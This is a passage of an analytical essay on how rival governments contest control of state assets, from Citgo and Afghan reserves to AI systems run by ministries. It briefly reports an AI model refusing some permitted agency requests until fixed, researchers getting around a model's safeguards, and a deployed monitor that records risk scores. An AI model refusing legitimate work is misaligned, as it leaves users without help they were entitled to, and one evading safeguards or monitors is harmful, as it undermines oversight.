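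At the same hearing, PDVSA's lawyer, Katherine Wellington, told the judges that the company was working on new boards for PDV Holding and Citgo, according to CiudadCCS's *Pdvsa prevé nombrar nuevas juntas directivas para sus filiales en EEUU*. CiudadCCS supports the government in Caracas and had no reason to understate the government's progress, so its report suggests that the March appointments had still not taken effect after seven months.

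The price was also in dispute. Venezuela considered $5.9 billion too little for Citgo. On 30 November Reuters reported that Gold Reserve had asked the Delaware court to reopen the auction after strong refining margins drove a large rise in Citgo's valuation (*Gold Reserve solicita a tribunal estadounidense reabrir subasta de Citgo*, La República, 2026). Gold Reserve wanted the court to cancel the sale and cited a bid of $12.13 billion, according to *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (Mann, 2026).

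The new bid is about twice the usual figure for Amber's offer. If it also includes money for the bondholders, though, it should be compared with Amber's full $8.5 billion, which it exceeds by about 43 per cent. Gold Reserve is not neutral, since it lost the auction and would benefit from another chance. Its argument still has merit, because a higher price would pay more of Venezuela's creditors and so cancel more of the country's debt.

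One argument against reopening the sale was that Crystallex and other creditors had already waited years for their money. Another was that bidders would offer less if courts cancelled approved sales whenever the asset rose in value, because they would bear the risk of a fall without being able to count on a gain. But the wait for OFAC and the appeal had already delayed the sale by a year, long enough for the price to become badly out of date, so much of Gold Reserve's case for reopening came from the Treasury's delay.

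### Who runs Citgo in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, Citgo's managers in Houston still appeared to answer to the boards that trace their authority to the opposition, and there were no reports that PDVSA's nominees had taken office. Ordinary management had continued through the dispute. In June, for example, Citgo named Catarina Collins Serra interim chief financial officer (CITGO, 2026). Amber had won the auction but did not own the shares.

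The directors' authority began with an Assembly that the United States no longer treats as representing Venezuela, and lawyers for their company's ultimate owner have told a federal court that it wants to replace them. An owner could ordinarily dismiss them the same day, but PDVSA could not remove them without asking OFAC first, even if they managed Citgo badly. The opposition's supporters may find this acceptable because it keeps Citgo out of Rodríguez's hands until an election, but it also means that no Venezuelan institution recognized by the United States can now hold the directors to account.

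## Freezing assets instead of handing them over

Someone has to run Citgo's refineries while others dispute who may choose its directors, but a bank that holds money or gold may refuse to pay either claimant until the dispute is over. Freezing assets this way can be less neutral than it looks. Afghanistan's central bank has been unable to use about $7 billion in New York since August 2021. In that time, the US government has sent half of the money to a fund in Switzerland, and victims of terrorism have sued for the other half.

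### What a custodian can do

The New York bank in the earlier example owes a foreign state $100 million and has received opposite orders from claimants A and B. It has five choices.

| Choice | What it may cost | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Obey A | A second $100 million, if a court later finds for B | A, who can spend the money at once |
| Obey B | A second $100 million, if a court later finds for A | B, even if B governs nothing |
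| Freeze the account | A lawsuit for breach of contract, and interest | Usually the claimant with other income |
| Ask a court to decide (interpleader) | Legal fees and months or years of delay | Often the claimant whom the host state recognises |
| Pass the money to a neutral manager | The manager's fees, and the risk of poor management | Whoever chooses the manager or writes the instructions |

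A bank can freeze an account on its own initiative or because the host state orders it to. Wells Fargo held back the Bank of China's deposit on its lawyers' advice and later had to pay interest for the delay. A bank that obeys a government order has a much better defence if a claimant sues.

Wells Fargo could have started an interpleader, in which the bank pays the money into court, or holds it subject to the judge's order, and leaves A and B to argue over it. The Bank of England did something similar with Venezuela's gold.

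Freezing assets protects the bank better than it protects the claimants. If the host state has recognised one claimant, the other may lose without any hearing on who actually governs, as Noriega's side did in New York. If the host state has not taken a position, the judge may need years to decide, and nobody can use the money until then. A claimant that collects taxes can also pay lawyers for longer than one that does not.

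Some assets lose value if nobody looks after them. Deadlines in a lawsuit can pass, and an investment fund may need to sell shares before they fall further. A judge can then appoint a receiver with the power to run the asset as well as hold it, as in Deutsche Bank's case. Governments sometimes appoint managers too, but a manager who is independent of A and B may still depend on the government that appointed them.

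### Myanmar's attempted withdrawal

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, installed a new central bank governor and detained Bo Bo Nge, a deputy governor and ally of the ousted leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. On 4 February someone acting in the central bank's name tried to move about $1 billion out of its account at the New York Fed. The Fed's safeguards stopped the transfer at first, and US officials then delayed approving it, according to Reuters' *U.S. blocked Myanmar junta attempt to empty $1 billion New York Fed* (2021). President Biden froze the money by executive order on 10 February.

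The generals appeared to be in firm control of the central bank when the order arrived, so checking that it came from the bank's offices would not have been enough to show that it was legitimate. Reuters also reported that the New York Fed's legal department consults the State Department, when appropriate, about changes that may affect who controls an account. For six days, delaying the payment had the same effect as a freeze. The delay did little harm, and an immediate payment would probably have been impossible to reverse.

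The freeze applied to only one account, though. Radio Free Asia's *Denying Junta Access to Myanmar’s Foreign Reserves Seen as Key Anti-Coup Goal* put Myanmar's reserves in other countries at an estimated $5.7 billion, so the New York money was about 15 per cent of the total. Activists wanted the other countries to act too, because the army already had the treasury and the government's ordinary revenue. If only one custodian freezes its account, a claimant can still draw on the others.

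### Afghanistan's divided reserves

The Taliban, an armed Islamist movement that had ruled Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001, captured Kabul on 15 August 2021. The same day, the US Treasury blocked the New York assets of Da Afghanistan Bank, the country's central bank. According to the Second Circuit's decision in *Havlish v. Taliban* (2025), the bank had only $90,000 in foreign reserves when the Taliban lost power in 2001, but more than $10 billion in assets by June 2021. These assets were mostly foreign currency from international donors, and about $7 billion was at the New York Fed.

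Many of the bank's senior officials, including the acting governor, fled or went into hiding. The Taliban named a new acting governor on 23 August and demanded the money. The United States still recognised Afghanistan as a state but recognised nobody as its government, whereas Maduro and Gbagbo each faced a rival whom it treated as the government.

On 11 February 2022 Biden issued an executive order that formally blocked the reserves. OFAC then directed the New York Fed to move $3.5 billion to a separate account, to be used only for the benefit of the Afghan people. Only people whom the Secretary of State had certified under section 25B could order transfers from that account. The Secretary certified two people, who founded the Fund for the Afghan People and moved the money to an account at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland.

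In Panama and Venezuela, section 25B had put into effect a decision about who governed. Here the Secretary accepted two representatives of a state without recognising any government that could have sent them. The wording allows this because it requires a representative of the foreign state. As a result, the choice of who would control $3.5 billion was left almost entirely to an American official.

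American officials say the money belongs to the central bank and they expect it to go back there eventually. The bank must first show that it is free of political interference and has adequate controls against money laundering and terrorist financing. It must also complete an outside assessment and accept an outside monitor. The Taliban chose the bank's governor, so the bank will have trouble showing that it is free of political interference, and the freeze has no obvious end while they remain in power.

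The fund had paid out nothing by the end of January 2025. The US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction then suggested that Congress and the Trump administration examine returning the money to American "custody and control", as WTOP's *The Taliban have no legal right to multibillion dollar Afghan fund* (2025) reported. At the end of 2025 the fund had $4.11 billion, about $170 million more than a year earlier, according to the Afghan Fund (2026). That growth of about 4 per cent is roughly what safe investments might earn, so the trustees probably spent little or nothing.

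In June 2026, almost four years after the fund began, its board approved a policy for paying out money. The two Afghan co-chairs, Anwar ul-Haq Ahady and Shah Mohammed Mehrabi, led the meeting in Washington and welcomed a new American board member. The fund is independent of the Taliban, but its independence from the United States is much less clear.

### The creditors' claim to the other half

The remaining $3.5 billion stayed in New York, where two groups of terrorism victims sought it. The larger group was mainly victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001, who held court judgments against the Taliban for supporting al-Qaeda. The others were victims of the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. They had no judgment against the Taliban yet and wanted a court to set the money aside until they did.

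The embassy victims lost because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally protects a foreign state's property from creditors. The appeal judges held in August 2025 that this protection covered the central bank because the bank belonged to a state that the United States still recognised.

Victims who already held judgments could use another law, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. It lets them collect from the blocked assets of a terrorist party or its "agency or instrumentality", and the judges agreed that it overrides a central bank's immunity. But they held that the bank had to have been the Taliban's agency on the day the Treasury blocked its money. That was 15 August 2021, the day Kabul fell and eight days before the Taliban appointed their own acting governor.

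The freeze helped expose the reserves to creditors because this law applies only to blocked assets, but freezing them early also protected them. If the Treasury had waited until September 2021, when the Taliban's appointees were running the bank, the creditors would have had a much stronger case. It is uncomfortable that the fate of $3.5 billion depended on how fast officials acted as a government collapsed. But the judges' choice of date makes sense, because the reserves had accumulated while the Taliban were fighting the Afghan state, and the Taliban had never been able to spend them.

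In March 2026 the full court voted eight to five against rehearing the case. Judge Richard Sullivan, who dissented in the Second Circuit's *En Banc Order* (2026), emphasised that the Taliban had filled the bank's leadership with loyalists, some of whom the United States had designated as terrorists. The dissenters thought this later takeover could make the bank an agency of the Taliban. Judge Steven Menashi also thought that Taliban control meant the bank no longer qualified as an organ of the Afghan state.

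*Havlish v. Taliban* (2026), a post on the legal blog TLB, disputes Menashi's reasoning. It argues that countries often want their central banks to be independent, so it makes little sense to deny a bank immunity because the state has too little control over it. Under the test the post prefers, courts would ask whether the bank does a central bank's work, such as setting monetary policy. Otherwise American judges would have to examine party influence and working conditions at central banks around the world. The objection is sound and matters well beyond Afghanistan, since a new ruler in any country is likely to put loyalists in charge of the central bank.

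The creditors obtained an extension until 31 August 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case (Supreme Court docket, *Fiona Havlish, et al., Applicants v. The Taliban, et al*, 2026). In October the attorneys general of 30 American states supported them, according to Ariana News' *Thirty US states seek access to Afghan assets for 9/11 victims* (2026), though the headline of Rahmati's *31 US States Back 9/11 Victims Seeking $3.5 Billion* (2026) puts the number at 31. In November, TLB's *Havlish v. Taliban*, the blog's collection of posts on the dispute, listed the petitions among cases to watch.

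The victims have valid judgments for attacks that killed several thousand people, and they have waited a long time for compensation. But if they win, Afghanistan's central bank will lose half the reserves it had in New York, money the Taliban could not access anyway.

### Receivers for Libya's investment fund

Libya's sovereign wealth fund, the Libyan Investment Authority, shows what a court can do when an asset needs someone to manage it. The UN froze the fund in 2011, during the uprising against Gaddafi. Its assets were valued at about $67 billion in 2012 and 2013. After Libya split in 2014, two men claimed to be the fund's chairman. The recognised government in Tobruk, in the east, had appointed Hassan Bouhadi, who worked from Malta. AbdulMagid Breish held the head office in Tripoli and relied on a rival government there.

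Libya's wealth fund was suing Goldman Sachs and Société Générale in London to undo transactions worth about $3.3 billion that it had made before Gaddafi's fall. MaltaToday's *Opposing Libya wealth fund factions seek common ground in bank lawsuits* reported that the lawsuits had "ground to a halt" because both factions claimed to speak for the fund. A freeze would not have helped, since the banks would have kept the disputed money while the lawyers waited for instructions.

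The two factions therefore planned to ask jointly for a receiver. On 2 July 2015 Mr Justice Flaux appointed receivers to manage the claims, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Commercial Court appoints receiver to manage $3.3 billion of litigation* (2015). The receivers were Mark Shaw and Shane Crooks of the accountancy firm BDO, whom Bouhadi's board had nominated. Libya Herald's *English High Court appoints receiver to manage LIA litigations* (2015) adds that they could keep the fund's law firm or, with the court's approval, choose another. The board said it would keep managing everything else.

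This solution was modest because the receivers only had to decide how to conduct two lawsuits that both factions wanted to win, not who governed Libya or who should run a $67 billion fund. The disputed transactions were equal to about 5 per cent of the fund's value. Rival claimants can more easily accept a neutral manager for a task like this than for a payroll, where every payment helps one side's soldiers.

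The chairmanship took much longer to settle. In the High Court case *Bouhadi v Breish* (2016), Breish relied on two Libyan Supreme Court decisions of November 2014 and on the Tripoli government's control of territory, much the same mixture of law and fact that Hobhouse had considered for Somalia. Mr Justice Blair declined to rule because he thought it "would be premature" while Libyan politicians were trying to form a unity government (O'Hannelly, *Rival LIA Chairmen Disagree on Court Findings*, 2016).

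Blair's caution was reasonable, since the new government might have replaced whichever chairman he chose. The Court of Appeal's *Mahmoud v Breish and Hussein* (2020) explains that the unity government had British and UN support from the start but did not unite the country. The dispute over the fund continued, and in August 2018 another chairman, Ali Mahmoud, asked the court to confirm his position and end the receiverships. Macfarlanes (2020), the law firm that represented Mahmoud, reports that Mr Justice Andrew Baker declared him validly appointed on 25 March 2020.

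By then there were several receiverships, and they had brought an unexpected expense. In *UK court confirms Ali Mahmoud Hassan Mohamed as lawful chairman*, the Libyan Investment Authority complains that Mahmoud's opponents paid for their case with assets that the receivers held. The complaint comes from Mahmoud's own institution, so it may be exaggerated. But if both sides can charge their legal fees to the disputed assets, neither has much reason to settle.

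### Venezuelan oil money at the US Treasury

The United States has gone further with Venezuela's oil income. Six days after American forces captured Maduro, President Trump signed an order giving a special legal status to money that the US government holds for Venezuela from sales of Venezuelan natural resources. The order, *Executive Order 14373* (2026), calls this money "Foreign Government Deposit Funds". It remains Venezuela's property and sits in accounts at the US Treasury.

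OFAC's licences direct payments into these accounts. For example, if an American company owed PDVSA $10 million for crude oil and $200,000 for local permits, *General License No. 52B*, dated 27 August 2026, allowed it to pay for the permits in Venezuela. The $10 million had to go into the Deposit Funds or another account that the Treasury named.

Under the order, the US Secretary of State decides how to spend the money, acting "on behalf of the Government of Venezuela", and may use it for public, governmental or diplomatic purposes. The Treasury must follow the Secretary's instructions and cannot allow any other use of the money. The Treasury is to consult the State, Justice and Energy departments where appropriate, but nobody is required to consult the Venezuelan government. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the United States over how officials apply it.

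The order describes the American role as custodial. Custodians ordinarily take instructions from the owner, but here the US government gives the instructions. This was easier to defend in January than after the United States recognised Delcy Rodríguez in March. She can ask the Secretary to spend the money on hospitals or salaries, but the order does not give her the power to require it.

The order benefits Venezuela by voiding any attempt by creditors to seize the money. Crystallex and the other creditors pursuing Citgo therefore cannot use the same courts to take the oil income. The law firm Mayer Brown's *New Executive Order Shields Venezuelan Oil Revenue in US Government Custody* (2026) notes that the order also centralises American control over any transfer. Venezuela still has to rely on the Secretary of State's judgment about its budget.

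### Whether a freeze is neutral

The case for a freeze is that the custodian does not have to choose between the claimants and risk paying the wrong one. The asset stays safe for whoever turns out to be entitled to it, and the population loses only time.

But the claimants rarely start with equal resources. Suppose A holds the capital and collects $50 million a month in taxes, while B is in exile and collects nothing. Before the dispute, the state also drew $10 million a month from a deposit abroad. If the bank freezes that deposit, A has less than if the bank had paid it, but still has its $50 million a month, while B loses the only money it might have obtained. The Taliban and Myanmar's generals could both keep governing with money they raised at home.

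A banker can fairly reply that the bank did not create this inequality and has no duty to correct it. Treating two people's orders alike is a kind of neutrality, even if it leaves one of them stronger. This is a good answer for a private bank, but it is less convincing from a host state that has also imposed sanctions, recognised one side or decided which payments to exempt, because that state has already tried to influence the outcome.

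A freeze only partly protects an asset, because its safety also depends on what the host state does afterwards. Creditors have pursued Afghanistan's money in New York for more than four years, and Biden's order on those reserves did not stop their lawsuits. A host state can shut creditors out, as Trump's order did for Venezuelan oil money. Libya's fund needed receivers to keep its own lawsuits alive.

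A freeze does the most harm to people who depend on the money now. The UN warned in November 2021 that if Afghanistan's banking system collapsed, the social cost "would be colossal". *Use of Afghanistan's Foreign Reserves to Satisfy Judgments Against the Taliban*, by the advocacy group Justice Initiative, links the banking collapse that followed to falling trade, inflation and mass unemployment, and cites a prediction that 97 per cent of Afghans would be poor in 2022. A worker who lost a job that winter gains nothing if the central bank recovers its reserves in 2030. An AI operator who suspended a pension system for both rival governments would face the same objection.

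Defenders of the freeze answer that the Taliban's seizure of power, not the custodian, caused the crisis, and that releasing the reserves would have given people on terrorism lists control of billions of dollars. The crisis certainly had other causes. International humanitarian aid to Afghanistan fell by about 70 per cent, from $3.27 billion in 2022 to $994.8 million in 2025, according to the US Department of Defense (2026). The reserves were out of reach throughout those years, so the freeze cannot explain the decline. The department also blames Taliban interference with aid for keeping women from getting medical treatment.

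The $4.11 billion fund in Switzerland would pay for about four years of relief at the 2025 level of aid, but a central bank that spent its reserves on food would have nothing left to support its currency. Niland (2026), in *Do Afghan lives matter?*, wants the fund to recapitalise the central bank instead, so that the money would work as reserves again. This would help the banking system most, but it would also give the Taliban's appointees the most control.

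Trustees could also pay a foreign banknote printer or electricity supplier directly and publish each payment. The Taliban would receive no cash, although they would still benefit by having less to pay for themselves. The fund was created in 2022 to make this kind of help possible. It paid out nothing in its first two years, which is hard to justify by uncertainty about who governs, because its trustees did not need the Taliban's signature. On 25 November 2026 the Taliban's economy minister, Din Mohammad Hanif, was still asking the UN mission in Kabul to help release the reserves, as Pajhwok Afghan News' *Hanif urges UNAMA to help lift sanctions, release Afghanistan’s frozen reserves* (2026) reported.

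## What control of a state AI system consists of

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, American institutions held Afghan government email as well as Afghan reserves. About two dozen government bodies, including the finance ministry, used Google's servers for official email, according to Arab News' *Google locks Afghan government accounts as Taliban seek emails* (2021). One unnamed person told Reuters that Google had temporarily locked some of these accounts. Google said only that it was "taking temporary actions to secure relevant accounts", according to Onmanorama's *Google locks Afghan govt accounts as Taliban seek emails* (2021).

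The Taliban held the ministries and their computers, but Google controlled access to ministers' email accounts. Locking the accounts probably protected people, because old emails could have helped the Taliban find former officials and people who had worked with foreigners. Reports at the time raised the same fear about the Afghan payroll and biometric databases. An AI system that does a ministry's work depends on outsiders in more ways than an email account does.

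### The six parts

Suppose a pensions ministry uses an AI system to decide whether a widow qualifies for a survivor's pension. When an official logs in, the system checks their credentials, then gives the model the ministry's standing instructions, which describe its job, the rules to apply and the cases to refer to a person. The system reads the marriage record and the husband's contributions through a connection to government data. The model runs on computing hardware, and its weights determine the decision it produces. The supplier corrects faults and provides newer versions.

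Control of the system has six parts: the weights, the hardware, the credentials, the standing instructions, the data connections, and the supplier's updates and support. A claimant who wants to keep the system running needs the first five together, but can usually manage without the supplier for a while. Someone who wants to stop it may need only one, because cancelling the accounts, cutting the power or disconnecting the population register would each stop it.

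Redirecting the system takes little more than an administrator's password. An administrator could add a line to its standing instructions to refuse every application from a rebellious province, and the system could apply it to thousands of cases the next morning. In a ministry without AI, the same order would have to reach hundreds of clerks, some of whom might ignore it or tell a journalist.

The supplier's training limits what standing instructions can achieve, sometimes unintentionally. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a general commercial version of Claude, the American company Anthropic's AI model, and it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A claimant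 that met similar refusals during a standoff might not get such help.

### Who holds each part

The table compares three ways for a government to run a state AI system. "Government" here means the officials who have the servers and passwords at the time, whichever claimant they follow.

| Part | Foreign supplier's cloud | Supplier's model on government servers | Open-weight model run by the state |
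|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Supplier | Government has a working copy; supplier keeps the original | Government, and anyone else who downloads them |
| Hardware | Supplier or its cloud partner | Government | Government |
| Credentials | Government manages staff log-ins; supplier can close the whole account | Government | Government |
| Standing instructions | Government, within limits the supplier sets | Government, within limits set in training | Government, which can also retrain the model |
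| Data connections | Government, though the supplier may hold copies of the data | Government | Government |
| Updates and support | Supplier | Supplier | The state's own engineers, or a firm they hire |

Under the first arrangement, the supplier can stop the system at any time, and a claimant who holds the capital can do little about it. The supplier could also give the account to the other claimant. Under the other two, the people in the government's own data centre can keep the system running or redirect it, and the supplier has much less power.

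The best evidence about a supplier's model running on government servers comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the US Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk.

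The department based its case partly on a fear that Anthropic might disable its software during an operation. Emil Michael, an under secretary, cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record link the episode to the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

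In April Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it in a classified setting, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access. The government version of Claude has a monitor that records a risk score for each request, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The court also found that the company's usage policy is purely contractual. Anthropic could sue a customer that broke it, but a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a president who has already ignored an election result.

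In September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate order excluding Claude from the department's systems. Anthropic had repeated that it had no "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes the model's behaviour in every new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The two courts applied different laws and reached different results, but their accounts of the technology are consistent. The supplier cannot stop the version already on the customer's servers, but it decides what the next version does and whether the customer gets it, so its influence grows as the installed version ages.

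Replacing a model also takes time. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported an estimate that removing Claude from Pentagon systems would take at least three months, partly because operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into models. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days. A rival government in a disputed capital may not have that long, although replacing the model in a payroll office is a much smaller job.

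### The American order of 12 June 2026

A state AI system is most exposed to the host state when it runs on the supplier's cloud. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The Commerce Department had required a licence for any export of the models to a foreign person (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

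Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. The US government had issued the order because it was worried about cyberattacks after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order was unrelated to rival governments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter against the technique and promised American officials earlier access to future models.

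A foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to it within hours for a reason unrelated to its own conduct. It could have switched to an older Claude model, because the order did not cover those. But if the host state wanted to isolate a particular claimant, it would probably forbid all service to that claimant, including the older models.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) argues that the order's quick reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. That is a fair criticism of the order as a security measure, but it is less reassuring for a government that needs the system every day, since nineteen days without it could include a payday. A host state trying to pressure a foreign ruler would also have less reason to back down than one that had cut off its own companies.

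The US government has kept this power over suppliers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI, another American AI company, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration has not published its framework for advanced models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models the framework covers, or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with other governments. In October, Michael said that export controls can keep AI companies in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

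A host state may be able to force a supplier to continue service as well as to stop it. In February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its restrictions. It is unclear whether that law could oblige a company to serve a foreign claimant, but a supplier cannot assume that its own government will let it decide whether to continue.

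### Adobe's notice to Venezuelan users

Suppliers may also cut off more people than the host state requires. The American order of August 2019 blocked the Venezuelan government's property, but the software company Adobe read it as prohibiting almost all transactions between American companies and people in Venezuela. In October, Adobe announced that it would deactivate every account in the country, as Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) reported. Private users who opposed Maduro would have lost access along with his government.

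PetaPixel (2019) reported that Adobe set the date at 29 October and at first refused refunds, then promised them to customers who had bought directly from it. The US government then granted a licence that let Adobe continue. Adobe told customers that anyone who had lost access would get it back within a week, and gave them 90 free days. Its enterprise licences were not affected.

Much of Adobe's software runs on the customer's own computer, so this case is also relevant to AI models that run on government servers. TechPowerUp explained that the programs contact Adobe's servers each time they start, and usually stop working after a 14-day grace period if they get no answer. The Pentagon's copy of Claude apparently has no such check, but another supplier could build one into its contract and software. A government that keeps the weights on its own servers would then still need the supplier's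 permission every two weeks. To test the system's independence, an official could disconnect it from the internet for a month and see whether it still works.

### How AI systems differ from money and gold

A copy of a model's weights does the same work as the original, whereas a general who copies the ledger of a bank in New York gets a list of debts but no money to spend. The model's supplier can refuse to send another copy, but it cannot disable the first one unless it built in a way to do so.

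Copying also means that the first claimant to take the system may not have sole use of it. Two claimants with a copy each could both award pensions and issue permits and tax demands in the state's name. A citizen might then hold a valid-looking permit from one government and a refusal from the other. It is harder for both claimants to have the official data and a bank willing to pay based on their systems' decisions.

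A large AI model needs specialised chips, electricity and people who can repair it, whereas gold needs little more than a guarded room. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. If each takes up one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which an official could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over six hours and carry out on a portable drive. Running the model would take at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. Those chips are much harder to smuggle, and soldiers can seize them or cut their power.

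Time also affects the assets differently. Venezuela's gold doubled in price while nobody could use it, but a model that nobody may update falls behind newer ones, and its information on tax rates or benefit rules goes out of date unless officials supply the changes. Freezing an AI system also causes harm sooner. A central bank can lose access to part of its reserves for weeks before anyone goes unpaid, but a ministry that uses AI to answer applications has a backlog on the first day.

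In Yemen and Libya, new central bank leaders could at first do little without the old staff. Ministries that run on AI need fewer willing officials, and in a standoff this is the most important difference. Each remaining employee may have more power, since one administrator can halt work that once took hundreds of clerks. But a ruler can more easily bribe, threaten or replace ten engineers than several hundred clerks, so civil servants' refusal to cooperate becomes a weaker check on him.

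### Estonia's data embassy

A government that fears losing its capital can keep its data abroad. Estonia agreed with Luxembourg on 20 June 2017 to store copies of its most important databases in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg government. The first ten included the treasury's information system, the pensions register and the population register, according to OpenGov Asia's *Estonian government approves agreement with Luxembourg* (2017). The agreement gives the data and systems immunity like an embassy's. e-Estonia's *Data embassy*, a government page, describes the site as fully under Estonian control.

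Estonia made the arrangement with cyberattacks, war and natural disasters in mind, and it is sensible for those. It would also have helped Yemen's recognised government in 2016, which could not get the lists of state employees from the Houthis. A recent copy of the payroll abroad would at least have shown the government whom it owed and how much.

Immunity keeps Luxembourg's police and creditors away from the servers, but it doesn't settle who the rightful user is if two rival Estonian governments each send an administrator. Luxembourg would have to let in one or neither, and would probably base that choice on which government it recognizes. If the old passwords still worked from Tallinn, whoever held the city might get in before Luxembourg had decided. The copy in Luxembourg would also start to go out of date once someone in Tallinn stopped the regular backups. Six months later it would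 still contain most people's dates of birth, but not the births, deaths and dismissals recorded since.

A data embassy could hold a model's weights and standing instructions as well as databases. If it also had enough chips, an exiled government could run its AI system from there. The government would still need banks to accept the system's payment orders and people inside the country to carry out its decisions.

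### How far open weights weaken a cut-off

A supplier's refusal may matter little if the state can download a model that is nearly as good as the one it has lost. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score on a common index.

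On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap between open and closed models at about four months. These comparisons exclude unreleased models, so the true gap is probably larger.

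The same figures show that the June order could have kept people from that level of ability for less than five months. The first closed model to match Ergo was Fable 5, one of the two models that Anthropic had to withdraw. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, and its weights became public on 4 November, so anyone with the hardware could then run it. Khawam adds that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. According to Mozilla, Washington has debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. A ban would not erase the copies that governments already have.

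For payroll and routine applications, a lag of three or six months hardly matters, because last year's models could do much of that work. Mozilla found that open and closed models could both handle tasks of under eight hours. The lag matters more for a claimant that wants the strongest available model to defend its own networks or break into its rival's.

A state that has not prepared faces a longer delay than the one Raschka measured. It must find chips, install the model, connect it to old databases, rewrite the standing instructions and test whether the new system makes different mistakes. If it rents the chips abroad, the cloud company's host state can cut it off again. Export controls on hardware could also slow it down. Open weights therefore give much more protection to a state that already runs them at home than to one that starts downloading them only when its supplier leaves.

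Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the model's weights, data and training code. Switzerland could keep using that model whatever a foreign company decided, although it would still need imported chips to replace old ones that failed.

### The first month after a lost election

In an invented country, a president loses an election but refuses to leave. His government uses an AI system for payroll and for decisions on pensions, permits and benefits. The supplier's home state recognises the winner and orders the supplier to stop serving him, which it does on the first morning of the month. The example rests on these assumptions:

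- The president holds the capital, the ministries and the state's data centre. The country's own central bank obeys him and has enough local currency for wages.
- The state pays 400,000 people on the last day of the month. In an ordinary month, 2 per cent of the payroll entries change because people join, leave or get promoted.
- The system decides 10,000 applications on each of the month's 20 working days. Before AI, 500 officials did this work at 20 cases a day each. Only 200 remain, and half of them refuse to work for him.
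- His engineers stay. They need 15 working days to install an open-weight model as a replacement, on chips the state already owns, and it then decides 5,000 cases a day.

**The supplier's cloud.** The system stops at once. The databases are still in the capital, so the president's officials take last month's payment file, change the date and send it to the central bank again. The file pays 392,000 people correctly, and soldiers whose ranks have not changed get their full pay on time. The other 8,000 entries are wrong, so some new recruits get nothing and people who left in the spring are paid for another month.

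The effect on applications is much worse. The 100 officials still at work decide 2,000 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 8,000 a day and reaches 120,000 after three weeks. The replacement then starts, which slows the growth to 3,000 a day, and the backlog reaches 135,000 at the end of the month. Without suitable chips, the backlog would have reached 160,000. Most of the people waiting are pensioners, parents and shopkeepers who had no part in the president's decision to stay.

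**The supplier's model on government servers.** The supplier stops answering calls, but the system still decides 10,000 cases a day. Wages go out as usual, with the changes included. Officials who refuse to work don't reduce the number of cases decided, whereas a refusal by half of the old staff of 500 would have halved it. The president's main worry is a fault that his own engineers can't repair.

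If a check like Adobe's stopped the software after 14 days without contact, the president would lose it after ten working days. His engineers would have started on the replacement at the beginning of the month, so he would have only the 100 officials for one week, then both the officials and the replacement for another. The backlog at the end would be 55,000, well under half the backlog with the cloud.

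When the state runs an open-weight model itself, the supplier is only a foreign firm that helps with maintenance. If the firm's engineers leave, the system continues as before, because it doesn't need anyone to renew its permission to run. The model's developer may disapprove of the president, but it can't cut off access by closing an account. The winner would have to persuade the state's own engineers to shut the system down, or the central bank to reject the system's payment files.

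She might have more success with the cloud supplier, which could give her officials access to the account. They would still need the payroll data. If the state had kept a copy abroad, as Estonia does, they could calculate within a day what every soldier and teacher was owed. But they could not pay those wages in local currency while the central bank obeyed the president.

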